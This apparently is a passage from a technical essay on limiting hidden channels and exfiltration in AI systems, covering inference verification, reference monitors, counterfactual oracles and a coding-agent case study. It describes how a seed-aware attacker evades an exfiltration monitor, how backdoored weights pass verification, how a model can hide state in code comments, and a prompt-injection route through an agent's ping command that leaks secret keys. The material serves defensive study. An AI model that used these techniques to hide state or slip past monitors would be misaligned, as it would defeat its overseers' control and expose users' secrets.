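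Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed it to stop an attacker who has taken over a server from smuggling out the model's weights in ordinary replies. In one common method of sampling, the model gives each possible token i a score lᵢ, the software divides it by a temperature T and adds a random number gᵢ from the seed, and the highest total wins:

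token = argmaxᵢ (lᵢ/T + gᵢ).

The provider logs each prompt, reply and seed, and a trusted server rechecks a random sample. Because the server already has the full reply, it can score every position in one pass instead of regenerating the reply token by token. For short texts, this is typically three to five times faster.

The check can't require an exact match. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they order a calculation, and this can change the winner when two tokens are nearly tied. The server therefore accepts a small set of plausible tokens, Aₜ, at each position t. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can choose only within those sets, so the whole reply can carry at most

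Σₜ log₂ |Aₜ| bits.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, Rinberg and colleagues cut the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5%, which slows theft of the model by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service with about a terabyte of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then the model may have lost much of its value.

Small secrets get much less protection. In their experiments, only about 2% of tokens were open to choice, and they approximate each of these as a choice between two. That gives 0.02 bits per token, so a reply of 400 tokens could carry about

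400 × 0.02 = 8 bits.

This is far below the 1,400 bits that an unrestricted sampler might hide, but it is enough to hold the time bomb's entire state. The figure is also a rough average, and an attacker might find prompts that leave more tokens open.

A patient attacker can keep the mismatches in each reply within the normal error rate. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore describes a monitor that combines evidence from many replies. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it after each reply by a factor that depends on how suspicious the mismatches are, and raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. If honest traffic keeps behaving as it did during calibration, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

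The monitor caught every simulated attack by a sender who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 replies on the four models. A sender who knew the seed could limit its changes to near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur. The monitor always caught such a sender on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but never caught one within 250 replies on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits per token, or about 12 bits in a 400-token reply. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that verification can slow the theft of weights without preventing the theft of small secrets.

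Verification also can't detect state that the model writes. If someone has fine-tuned a model to add hidden marks, as Salem and colleagues did, the trusted server runs the same weights on the same prompt, gives the same marks a high score, and finds that every token matches. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case because the leak is the model's intended behaviour. A customer with a clean copy of the weights could discover that a provider had substituted an altered version, but not that the original came with a planted behaviour.

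Even so, verification removes most of an attacker's control over sampling, and the provably undetectable codes depend on that control. It requires a secure log, an uncompromised server and no other leaks, such as timing. Customers of closed models can't run the check because they don't have the weights.

### Rules outside the model

Each of these designs needs something to enforce it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points out that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism," so a model with a planted behaviour could ignore an operator's instruction not to read old notes.

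Bhattarai and Vu use a reference monitor instead. The model proposes an action from a fixed set, and the monitor allows or denies it. If the monitor works correctly and checks every action, no text the model writes can cause a forbidden action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes changes to stored state among the actions that need checking, which matters here because what the model stores now can become its input later.

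A single overlooked action can defeat the scheme. The same paper describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many network commands, but not before running "ping", which tests a connection. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out as part of the address it pinged.

Enforced access rules can reliably stop a session from reading last week's notes, but hidden information can still pass through permitted notes and the model's choice of permitted actions.

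### Changing what the model is rewarded for

In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy applied Lampson's confinement problem to powerful AI systems. As Armstrong and O'Rourke describe his proposal, the system would be kept in a "box" and affect the outside world only by answering questions over a single channel. They note that even if the box is perfect, the system can still influence the world through its answers. Their counterfactual oracle removes the reward for using that influence.

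With some small probability, an erasure event E occurs. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. If F is the quantity to predict and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that pays most, on average, for the true expected value. The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected outcome if nobody reads the prediction.

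In a loop, this means that no reward depends on what a later session does with the answer, so training does not encourage the model to hide state in it. The erasure has to be complete, though. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question after erasing the first oracle's answer, because the first could then base its prediction on people reading the second's answer.

The design suits only questions whose answers software can eventually check. It also gives poor predictions when the answer affects the outcome. In a small experiment, a neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Its predictions became accurate when they were erased, but when investors saw a prediction, the company's profit rose to 30% above the predicted figure.

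*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasures occur only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so the operators don't have to discard real answers. *MONA* (2025) proposes a more general change to training, which rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness, but not for what happens later. If the agent hid a record in today's document that improved next week's revision, training would not reinforce this behavior unless the overseer had approved of it. But the agent may fail to learn good long-term strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

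These proposals could discourage organic implicit memory, but they do nothing about a behaviour that an attacker has already trained into the weights.

### One coding agent under three designs

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its billing software. With no restrictions, the agent reads and writes the code repository, its own notes, the bug tracker and the test logs, so all four are return paths. The company considers three designs:

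- **Reset.** After each task, the company deletes the notes, logs and working files and keeps only the finished code and the reply in the bug tracker.
- **One-way flow.** Every session reads a fixed copy of the code that people wrote, and writes its changes to a release repository that no coding session may read.
- **Short list.** The agent reads a bug report and the current code, then names one of 64 modules as the likely cause. A programmer writes the fix.

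| Design | Return paths that remain | Work the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Finished code, its comments, and replies in the bug tracker | Resume an unfinished job from its notes, or learn from a failed attempt |
| One-way flow | Text that people bring back, such as a bug report quoting the new code | Debug or extend its own changes |
| Short list | The programmer's fix, which shows which module the agent chose | Write or edit code |

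The reset leaves the widest channel open, because the code is the product and a later session has to read it. Comments, names and the order of functions can easily encode eight bits.

One-way flow closes that path, but the fixed copy soon goes out of date. If the agent changes a random 2% of the files each week, only 0.98⁵², or about 35%, are unchanged after a year. The agent would then spend much of its time on code the company no longer runs. The company could update the copy only with code people had written from scratch.

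The short list limits each task to six bits, though the bits add up across tasks. It also removes most of the benefit of a coding agent. A company might reasonably accept that loss for the few modules that handle keys or payments, and use resets for the rest.
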